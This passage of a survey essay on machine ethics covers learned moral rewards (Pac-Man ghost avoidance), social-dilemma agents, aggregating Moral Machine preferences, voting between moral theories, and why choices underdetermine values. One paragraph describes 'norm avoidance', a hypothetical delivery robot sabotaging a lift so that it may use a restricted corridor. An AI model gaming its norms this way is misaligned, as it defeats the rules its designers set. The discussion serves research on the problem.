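At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the task policy until the character swallowed a capsule, switched to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then returned to the task policy. An engineer can see which policy made each move, whereas ethics shaping blends everything into one policy. This helps when something goes wrong, though it doesn't explain why that policy made the move.

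The ghost-avoiding demonstrations also came from a program. Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred human players, but instead they trained an agent with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore recovered a penalty that the researchers had written. They also gave the algorithm the number of ghosts eaten as one of only four features, so it didn't have to identify ghosts as relevant.

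Because this artificial demonstrator played well, the orchestrator could improve the score only slightly. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, and the constraint policy alone averaged only about 100 points less. Real people who avoided ghosts but played badly would leave more room for improvement and test the method better.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with λ. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. The robot's behaviour in the detour also changes abruptly, once the penalty passes 4. A designer who adjusts λ slightly could therefore get a much larger change in behaviour than expected.

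### Whether the learned numbers are moral

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that there is no principled basis for calling the *Pac-Man* agent's behaviour moral. In their view, an action can be morally good or bad only relative to a moral standard, and in reinforcement learning the natural standard is a separate moral reward function. The *Pac-Man* demonstrations produced a single set of weights that mixes playing well with sparing ghosts.

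| Event | Score in the game | Weight learned from high-scoring play | Weight learned from ghost-avoiding play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +139 | +55 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +282 | −971 |
| Losing | −500 | −949 | −234 |

The learned weights are in thousandths. In the last column, eating a ghost and losing the game both have negative weights. Nobody thinks it's immoral to lose at *Pac-Man*, but the weights don't distinguish moral objections from other reasons for avoiding something. A player who avoided ghosts because chasing them is risky might well produce similar weights to one who thought eating them was wrong.

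The objection is right about the numbers, but the moral judgment doesn't have to appear inside the agent, because whoever chose the demonstrations as examples of good conduct already made it. A separate function labelled "moral" would also contain only numbers, and would deserve the label only if somebody had good reasons for choosing those numbers. The table also suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare play with and without the limit. Only the weight on ghosts changes sign between the two learned columns, so the comparison shows fairly clearly what the limit is.

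Knoks and Slavkovik don't claim that their criterion should be decisive, but it matters in practice. If an agent hurts somebody, an investigator will want to know whether it gave the harm too little weight or the task too much, and a blended reward makes that hard to establish.

They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026), which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values. The agent first maximises the reward for the highest value, then uses the next value to choose among the policies that remain, and so on. If avoiding harm ranks above speed, no number of saved steps can justify walking over a baby. But if every route carried even a tiny risk of harm, the robot would stay where it was and never fetch the milk. Knoks and Slavkovik object to the fixed ranking because the order of importance can change. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise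 to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise can outweigh somebody's welfare.

### Writing the moral reward by hand

If the moral part of the reward should be separate and readable, a designer could simply write it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote several such rewards and trained pairs of agents on them for 10,000 rounds of three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. Three of the rewards depend only on what happens in the current round:

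| Agent's move, opponent's move | Payoffs in the game | Utilitarian (sum of payoffs) | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 and 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 and 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The equality reward is 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum. A fourth, "deontological" agent loses 5 points if it defects when its opponent cooperated in the previous round.

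The utilitarian, kind and deontological agents always cooperated with one another by the end of training. A selfish agent, trained on its own payoffs, exploited all three in every run. It could exploit the utilitarian agent because, in the payoff table, cooperating against a defector produces a total of 5 and defecting only 4, so the utilitarian agent gives up one point to give its opponent two more. The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish one, but it also defected in half of its games against a copy of itself, presumably because its reward is the same whether both cooperate or both defect.

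The deontological result is odder. The agent always cooperated, even with a persistent defector, although its reward after an opponent has defected is zero whatever it does. It probably cooperated in those cases because of the way the program broke ties.

In the second game, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the selfish agent exploited these three agents in just over half of the runs. Agents that exploit nobody but defend themselves badly would be a poor choice to trade in a market or drive on a road. People in ultimatum games give up money to refuse unfair offers, so a reward learned from their play might include some of the retaliation that these formulas left out. Tennant and colleagues suggest studying norms that punish defectors, and rewards that mix selfish and moral aims. Mixed rewards would be closer to the practical problem, because their moral agents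 had no other task.

A hand-written reward doesn't determine how an agent's behaviour will look, either. In Shiravand and André (2024), *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, one simulated player can produce a resource and the other can take it. Taking it gives the highest combined payoff. But when the producer was selfish, a taker trained to maximise that payoff usually left the resource alone, provided it could link its past actions to later rewards. An observer might think the taker was following a rule against theft.

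### Combining rules with learning

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) recommends combining written principles with learning. Rules are easy to inspect but don't cover situations their writers failed to foresee. Learned values can cover some of those situations, but nobody can guarantee what the agent has learned. In one design the paper reviews, a supervisor program uses formal logic to remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor uses a looser list of permissible actions instead. This works well when a harmless option exists, but a simulated dilemma offers none, so the agent may often have to choose from the looser list.

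Two systems from earlier sections combined hand-written terms with values learned from people. The Ethical Decision Head (2026) added its safety constraints to the learned reward at a smaller weight, while the agents in Oliveira and colleagues' donation game (2025) had a hand-written penalty for running out of money. The second arrangement seems safer, because the hand-written term protects against an outcome the designer can foresee and the learned term affects what the agent does otherwise. But the donation game was very simple.

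In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) combines a learning agent with advisors that represent different stakeholders, such as the user or the law. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and an algorithm extracts those arguments from data so that nobody has to write them all. He also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms instead of following them.

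Suppose a delivery robot may use a restricted corridor only when the lift is broken. If the corridor is quicker, the robot could learn to break the lift. It would then have permission to use the corridor on every trip, so a penalty for unauthorised use would never apply. A reward term learned from human conduct might prevent this, because people who walk past a working lift almost never sabotage it. The training records would have to include people near the lift, and the learned penalty for sabotage would have to outweigh the reward for saving time.

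## Combining the choices of people who disagree

An agent in a dilemma can take only one action, but the people whose choices trained it usually disagree about what that should be. Somebody has to combine their choices, and different methods favour different people.

### Averaging the same hundred players

In the invented crash dilemma, 54 of the 60 players in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B swerved. The fitted reward difference between swerving and staying is 2.20 for group A and −0.41 for group B. An engineer who wants a single reward difference for everyone could calculate it in several ways.

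| Calculation | Reward difference | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the choices, then fit | 0.85 | Each recorded choice |
| Fit each group, then average by group size | 1.16 | Each player's fitted score |
| Fit each group, then take the plain average | 0.90 | Each group |

Pooling gives more influence to people who play more often. Averaging the fitted scores gives more influence to groups whose members agree with one another, because a group's score more than doubles when its agreement rises from 90% to 99%. The plain average gives each player in group B one and a half times the influence of a player in group A.

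All three numbers are positive, so a car that maximised only this reward would swerve whichever number the engineer used. If the task reward also gave 1 point for staying in the lane, the car would swerve only under the second calculation.

Pooling everyone's choices and averaging the groups' log-odds can favour opposite actions. Suppose 50 of the 60 players in group A swerve but only one of the 40 in group B does. Pooling favours swerving by 51 to 49, while the average log-odds of swerving, weighted by group size, is −0.50, which favours staying. The engineer has to decide whether a nearly unanimous minority should outweigh a more divided majority.

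With the original numbers, a car that takes the pooled favourite overrides group B's majority every time. A car that copies a player picked at random would stay 30% of the time. A car that picks a group at random, in proportion to size, and follows that group's majority would stay 40% of the time. Picking a group gives group B its full share of the decisions but gives no weight to the 22 players who disagreed with their own group.

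### A preference model for every voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed resolving ethical dilemmas by a simulated vote. Their system fits a preference model to each voter's pairwise choices, combines the models into one summary, and uses the summary to decide what a car should do. They built it from 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 voters.

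The system describes each outcome with 23 features, 20 of which count the different types of character. Each voter has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum. The fitting uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, so the probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The summary is just the average of all 1.3 million lists. Consulting every model would take too long in an emergency, so the averaging happens in advance, and the car picks the outcome with the highest average score.

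Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this outcome at least ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up in a voter's ranking. Most familiar voting rules qualify, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them. They also proved that under two of these rules, removing losing outcomes never changes the winner.

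These guarantees apply to votes simulated from the summary model, not to a vote among the original people. Suppose two voters favour swerving by 1 point each and a third favours staying by 3. On average, they favour staying by a third of a point, so the car stays, although two of the three would have swerved. Every qualifying rule also selects staying, because the model averages the voters' preferences before the simulated vote.

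Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the summary picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But this test compares two calculations based on the same fitted models, so it doesn't show that the models match the people.

The average voter made about 14 comparisons, too few to determine the 23 weights in a voter's model. In simulations with 20 features, the fitted models chose the right winner 74.6% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 88.2% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may not be enough for accurate individual models, but expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging should cancel random noise, but it will not remove a bias that voters share. Noothigattu and colleagues also question whether a car should consider gender or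 profession at all, and they intended the system only for cases that no technical or legal constraint decides.

### Learning about one person from others

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) addressed the shortage of data with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution shared with other people and estimates both together. If someone has answered only a few questions, their estimated weights are close to the group's, and they move away from it as the person answers more. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the model predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately than fitting each voter separately.

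As a simplified example with rates instead of weights, suppose a new player faces the crash dilemma three times and stays each time. From those choices alone, the best estimate is that the player always stays, which is hardly credible after only three choices. The model can also use the player's group. In group A, 10% stay, and if the model treats this as equivalent to ten earlier choices, the estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 31%. For a player from group B, where 60% stay, it is (6 + 3)/13, or 69%.

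Both players did the same thing, but the model predicts that one will swerve and the other will stay. This is statistically sensible, and the group matters less as choices accumulate. After 30 consecutive stays, the estimate for the player from group A would be 78%. But few visitors to a website play that long, so their models will mostly reflect their group. The method also doesn't specify how to combine people's preferences once it has estimated them.

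### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging weights gives minorities too little influence. In their model, everyone in a group has the same preferences, represented by an arrow of length 1 in the space of features. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree in half of all cases, and groups whose arrows are 180 degrees apart disagree in every case.

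The minority's share of the disputed cases is then the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 40% at 90 degrees, the average lies 33.7 degrees from the majority, so the minority wins 33.7/90, or 37%, of the disputes. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more:

| Share of cases the groups dispute | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
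|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 39% |
| One half | 16% | 37% |
| Two thirds | 12% | 34% |
| Five sixths | 6% | 26% |

These figures assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly. If people can misreport them, the majority can always find a report that makes the average exactly match its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has a stable outcome in pure strategies (one where neither group gains by changing its report). With a minority of 40%, such an outcome exists unless the groups disagree about more than roughly 77% of cases.

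The strategic result seems less worrying for the Moral Machine, whose visitors click on pictures and can't submit a list of weights. The concern is still plausible, because experiments by Treiman and colleagues showed that people change their choices to influence what a machine learns.

A defender of averaging could reply that majority voting is worse. If each of two groups votes as a bloc, the larger group wins every vote, so a minority that wins 37% of disputes under averaging is doing comparatively well. Koster and colleagues' agent learned to win votes in groups of four, so it too could have neglected one player as long as the other three were satisfied. Taking the median of each weight doesn't help the minority either, since Feffer and colleagues show that the majority would then always win, even when everyone is honest.

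The assumption that all arrows are the same length also matters, and Noothigattu and colleagues' system doesn't make it. Voters who choose very consistently can have larger weights, which move the average more. A consistent minority could therefore win more than its share, as group B does in the 51-to-49 example. So averaging doesn't always disadvantage minorities, but the method looks more arbitrary, because a group's influence depends on how predictable its members are.

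Some evidence from real choices supports the objection. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fitted models to countries in the Moral Machine data and made decisions over 100 rounds with 100 options each. A single model trained on equal numbers of choices from every country did not blend their views even roughly in proportion. The paper recommends keeping the countries' models separate and combining their outputs with voting rules designed to give each group a fair share of decisions over the whole series.

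Copying a randomly chosen person also gives minorities their proportional share and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. But Feffer and colleagues cite economists who think this leaves too much to chance for momentous decisions. Sharing out decisions over time has a similar drawback in crashes, since a pedestrian might be hit only because it was one group's turn to decide, and the fairness of the whole series is unlikely to make up for that. Proportional rules seem better suited to repeated decisions with smaller stakes, such as dividing donated food between charities. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values, and recommend giving people a way to debate them.

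### Voting between moral theories

A designer can combine moral theories instead of people's choices. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) gave each theory a credence, or weight, with all the credences summing to 1. The simplest agent multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence and picks the action with the highest total. This works only if the theories' scores are on the same scale. Expressing one theory's scores in units a million times smaller would make its numbers a million times larger, and that theory would dominate the total.

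Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units. They tried two voting methods on trolley problems in a small simulated grid. In the basic problem, X people are on the main track and one is on the side track:

| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −X |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 |

In Nash voting, a sub-agent represents each theory and has a fixed budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The program weights each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Through reinforcement learning, each sub-agent learns to spend its budget in the way that maximizes its own theory's score.

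When an episode has only one decision, neither sub-agent has a reason to save votes, so the theory with more credence always wins. With 51% credence in deontology, the agent does nothing whether there are two people on the main track or a thousand. Ecoffet and Lehman found some sensitivity to the stakes when each episode contained two dilemmas, because the sub-agents then had a reason to save votes for the second.

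Nash voting also fails to produce compromises. In another version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing scores best under utilitarianism and worst under deontology, while diverting scores in between under both. With Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, even when its credences in the two theories were nearly equal.

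Variance voting removes tactical voting. For each theory, it subtracts the average from the actions' expected scores and divides by the square root of the scores' average variance across the situations the agent meets. It then multiplies each theory's results by the credence in that theory, adds them up for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. This method responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when credences were similar, but options that nobody wants can change its decisions.

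Suppose the agent always faces five people on the main track. With two actions, variance voting diverts the trolley whenever utilitarianism has more than 50% credence. Ecoffet and Lehman's "doomsday" version adds a third action, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. Neither theory favours this action, but adding it widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that rescaling almost eliminates the utilitarian gap between diverting and doing nothing. Diverting now requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 89%.

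A program could delete doomsday from the list, since it is the worst option under both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. Some such failure may be unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no deterministic voting system can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result. Variance voting respects unanimity. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options instead.

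### Is a share of players a credence?

Ecoffet and Lehman left the designer or a survey to set the credences. Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived them from choices people made in the Moral Machine. They selected dilemmas with one person against two to five, or two people against a larger group, and counted swerving to save the larger group as utilitarian and staying on course as deontological. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate a credence in utilitarianism for each pair of group sizes.

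With only two options, the fitted Bradley–Terry probability for an option is the share of people who chose it. If 70 of 100 players swerve, the credence in utilitarianism is 0.7. Thapa and colleagues put these credences into Ecoffet and Lehman's agents. With one person on the side track, Nash voting always diverted the trolley when more than one person was on the main track. Variance voting did the same, except when exactly two people were on the main track.

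Thapa and colleagues conclude that human preferences brought the agent's decisions closer to people's. They compared the results with those from randomly chosen credences, which is an easy standard to beat. In a single decision, Nash voting follows whichever theory has more than half of the credence, so the agent does what most players did. Counting the players' choices would have produced the same decision without reinforcement learning. When two people were on the main track, the agent did nothing under variance voting even though the credence favoured diverting, so the more elaborate method moved it away from the majority.

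Their method also counts the stakes twice. More people will presumably choose to save five than to save two, which raises the credence in utilitarianism, even though the utilitarian score already counts the number of people. The number of pedestrians in the road shouldn't affect how confident someone is that utilitarianism is true.

That is one reason to doubt that the share of people who chose an act is a credence in a moral theory. Another is that the act doesn't identify the theory, just as it didn't for the students who faced the mice. If each of the hundred players gave utilitarianism a credence of 0.7, they might all swerve, and the method would then assign it a credence of 1.

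Even if every player did act on a theory, 0.7 would be a strange estimate of the probability that the more popular theory is true. Suppose the two theories were equally likely to begin with, and each player independently had a 60% chance of picking the correct one. If 100 players split 70 to 30, the odds in favour of the more popular theory would be 1.5⁴⁰ to 1, or about eleven million to one. If each player instead had a 50% chance of being correct, the split would provide no evidence for either theory.

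The credence of 0.7 makes more sense as a share of influence. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a credence as the fraction of an imaginary electorate that favours a theory, and a designer might reasonably give a view held by 70% of people 70% of the votes. But this is a claim about fair representation, so the minority objection applies again. Group B's members mostly stayed, and Nash voting with this credence would override them every time.

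### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also treat credences as a proxy for the share of people who support a theory, but argue that they should change with the situation. People answer simulated dilemmas in which the consequences are certain, whereas a real machine may have to guess them. They think utilitarian evaluations should count for less when it does, and fixed rules should count for less in unfamiliar situations. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, was not written with an ambulance in mind.

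The main example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another, which might save many people if the blockade continues. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, so the method multiplies the utilitarian credence for the insulin room by 0.1 and rescales the two credences to add up to 1. They become 0.13 and 0.87 for the insulin room and stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the patient's room.

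The robot saves the patient, but it would also have done so under the original credences. Szabo and Modgil give saving the patient a deontological score of 3 and saving the insulin a utilitarian score of 1, with zeros elsewhere. Weighted by those credences, saving the patient scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and saving the insulin scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

In a second example, the adjustment does change the decision, even though both theories favour the insulin. The insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under the other. After the adjustment, the insulin scores 2.2 and the patient 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They argue that it is not necessarily a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

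The comparison isn't very convincing, because the reversal depends on where the second theory's scale starts. If that theory's scores were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, it would still favour the insulin by the same amount, but the robot would save the insulin. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores can change the decision when each action has its own credences, but not when the credences are fixed.

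It may be better to account for an unreliable forecast inside the utilitarian calculation, by giving the insulin a lower expected value when the blockade might end soon. That would leave the credences unchanged and keep the robot from overriding both theories.

Szabo and Modgil's broader point still matters for dilemma games. They imagine people who say that a car in a tunnel should hit the wall, killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. In a real tunnel, the car might scrape along the wall instead, with some risk to its passenger and one pedestrian. These people never saw that option, so their choices don't show whether they would still want the passenger to die. Szabo and Modgil's work is purely formal, and they did not train or test an agent.

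### One agent for everyone or one for each community

If groups A and B each had their own car, 78 of the hundred players would get a car that did what they had chosen (54 in group A and 24 in group B), compared with 70 if everyone had the same car. This is a modest gain, and the other 22 players would still be overruled.

The case for separate agents depends a lot on who bears the consequences. A kitchen robot mostly affects the people who live with it, but a car also affects pedestrians, who have no say in which group's car they meet. It would be very hard to justify giving ethnic or religious groups on the same road cars that behave differently, since the risk to a pedestrian would depend on the driver's background. Separate agents for each country are easier to defend, because people in a country share roads and laws and can change the rules through politics.

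*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats countries as voters on a common policy. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each country's Moral Machine choices and, in one version, has each country approve the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that score highest under its fitted weights. Because each country is a single voter, people who disagree with most of their compatriots have little influence.

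Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals. In Oliveira and colleagues' kitchen game, cultural group explained very little of the variation in how much players shared. A household robot that shared more because its owners were Latino would misjudge many of them and treat a small average difference as a fixed rule about how Latino people behave.

The agents could also widen the difference between groups that they were built to reflect. Players in the kitchen game shared more after receiving help, so a generous robot might make its owners more generous, while a selfish one might not. A designer who then collected new data would find a larger gap and might take it as proof that the original agents were right.

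A designer can reduce this risk by grouping people by how they choose instead of by ethnicity or nationality. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing their single summary with a small number of models that together represent the voters, but they leave open how to combine those models when the car has to act. A household robot wouldn't need to combine them. It could start with the model that best fits its owner's first few choices and let the owner correct it.

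## Why the same choices fit different values, and what training does with the error

Any way of combining people's preferences starts from an estimate of what each person values, and choices alone never settle that estimate. In the invented crash dilemma, 70 of 100 players swerve. With a term for reliability added, the Bradley–Terry formula for such choices is

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−βv)

where v is how much more the players value swerving than staying, and β is how reliably they act on what they value. The log fixes only the product βv, at 0.85, and very different players could have produced it:

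| Kind of player | β | v | Share who swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, with a small preference for swerving | 8.5 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Erratic, with a large preference for swerving | 0.1 | 8.5 | 70% |
| Prefers staying, but tends to choose against his own preference | −1 | −0.85 | 70% |

If a car's task reward gives 1 point for staying in its lane, the car should swerve for the erratic players and stay for the other two kinds. Recording another million players would only confirm the 70%. The reward function behind their choices is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not single it out.

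Not knowing β matters less when the agent has no other reward, because a wrong β stretches or shrinks every value by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with the wrong positive β still ranks all policies correctly. But β has to be the same throughout the log. Suppose players swerve 70% of the time in two dilemmas, but β is 2 in the first, where they had time to think, and 0.5 in the second, where they had to hurry. The true advantage of swerving over not swerving is 0.42 in the first and 1.69 in the second, but a learner that assumes a constant β treats them as equal. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β wherever biases are likely to distort judgment, which requires knowing where those biases are likely.

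### Many rewards for one way of playing

Games with several steps are ambiguous even if players never make mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

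Here π(s) is the action the policy takes, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the discounted return from there under the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows that the reward for the current state drops out because the player gets it whatever he does next.

V is a weighted sum of rewards, so these conditions are linear. If two reward functions satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them. Observed play can therefore rule out reward functions, but it can never narrow them down to one.

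Players who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their values than perfect players do, because how often they pick an inferior option shows how much worse they consider it. But a learner still can't detect potentials, which are terms a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses this remaining ambiguity.

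Suppose a driver turns left at a junction to reach a clear road. One reward function gives 10 points for being on the clear road, and another gives 10 points for turning left at the junction. Without discounting, both predict the same driving. If the clear road is on the right in the next town, an agent trained on the first function turns right and an agent trained on the second turns left.

Watching the driver in both towns would distinguish the two functions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing choices in two environments that work differently enough can identify the reward up to a constant, and observing people with different planning horizons can identify their discount factors too. This requires a second game and people to play it. Oliveira and colleagues built six new kitchen layouts, but nobody played them.

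### Telling values from biases

More environments help only if the learner knows how people turn values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Every reward function fits that policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy.

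Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Three absurd pairs come out close to the minimum:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person did
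- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person did

Each of the absurd pairs requires a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No pair can be much shorter, because running any of them reproduces the behaviour. A realistic account of a person needs more detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Preferring short programs therefore favours the absurd pairs. It also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The third player in the table is one such reversal.

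Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair must be longer, but don't prove it, and their results assume a "reasonable" programming language. The reversal is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify a person's values. Yet people infer what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. One might be that a driver who hits a pedestrian probably didn't want to.

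*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves something similar for pairwise choices. It adds a default to the model, a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value, and shows that any set of values can reproduce the data exactly, given the right defaults. In the mirrored crash dilemmas from an earlier section, the players' choices implied a reluctance to swerve. The agent should learn that reluctance if the players objected to redirecting harm but not if they froze, and their choices would be the same in either case.

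### Wrong assumptions about the player

A learner has to assume something about how players choose. Skalse and Abate found that if it assumes perfectly optimal players, it can't tolerate any error in that assumption. If it assumes noisy players, it will still find the best policy as long as they take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. This allows for a lot of carelessness, but not for a bias that leads most people to the worse option.

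Neither kind of learner is robust to a wrong discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. They regard 0.5 as very large. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the learner can't guarantee that the distance between its learned reward function and the true one is below 0.5.

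Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel out, and a player would ignore the room. At 0.91, the visit loses 10 points. Larger rewards can make this difference arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, and few people have values like that. Restricting the learner to plausible rewards might restore some guarantees. But assuming a constant discount factor is probably wrong for most people, who tend to discount steeply at first and then more slowly. Crash dilemmas with a single decision avoid this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of the chooser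 led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the player considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because its packaging is flashy. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Suppose 50 of the 70 players who swerved hadn't seen the person at the side. Of the 50 players who saw everybody, only 20 swerved, so most of them preferred to stay. A learner that assumes all the players saw everybody would infer the opposite from the log.

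Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds with patches of lava. They measured regret, the return the robot loses because of its wrong assumption. When the simulated person could give the best possible demonstration, average regret was close to zero. When the robot wrongly assumed the person could, but its list of options included all the person's real ones, regret averaged 0.23. When the list also left out some of the person's real options, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. In one such case, the person chose the better of two poor routes. That route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to take long routes through lava.

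This mistake is easy to make with dilemma games, because their designers deliberately remove the harmless option. A learner that didn't know the brakes had failed would conclude that the drivers chose to hit people when they could have stopped. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. That tends to help when the best option was available, but in a dilemma game it wasn't, so the designer should give the learner the exact list of options.

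### What narrows the possibilities, and what it costs

The simplest assumption is that people are more likely to choose what they value more. This rules out the third player in the table, but it leads to the wrong conclusion about what people value wherever a bias affects most of them.

A stronger assumption fixes the value of one action in advance, for example by treating staying in the lane as worth zero in every state. If the discount factor and the rest of the model are right, this can leave exactly one reward function that fits the choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so the designer may not discover the mistake until the agent enters a new situation.

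The need for assumptions is especially clear when players are still learning the game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the only assumption is that a player's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, an algorithm can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how the player ranks the other actions. Assuming that the player is noisily rational throughout limits the error in the whole reward function. But such a player must already know the value of every action, which is doubtful for a beginner.

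A designer could instead measure people's mistakes in a practice round with a known goal. Suppose the designer tells players to avoid the larger pile of cones, and one in ten steers into it by accident. If the same error rate applies to the crash dilemma, the share p who wanted to swerve satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7, so p is 75%. This method works only if people make mistakes as often with cones as with pedestrians, which may not be true.

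Asking players questions gives information that more recordings can't. A designer could ask whether a player saw both groups, or show him a replay and ask whether he meant to stay. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) also argues for intervening, because a biased user in one environment can look the same as an unbiased user in a rescaled one. But questions take time, and players who know that a machine is learning may answer in order to teach it. People also change their minds about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about choice, and some switched sides after hearing an argument.

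### From what people value to what they ought to value

Even if a learner overcame all of these problems and knew exactly what every player valued, it wouldn't follow that an agent ought to act on those values. David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to inferring wants from behaviour, but it also applies to inferring right conduct from wants.

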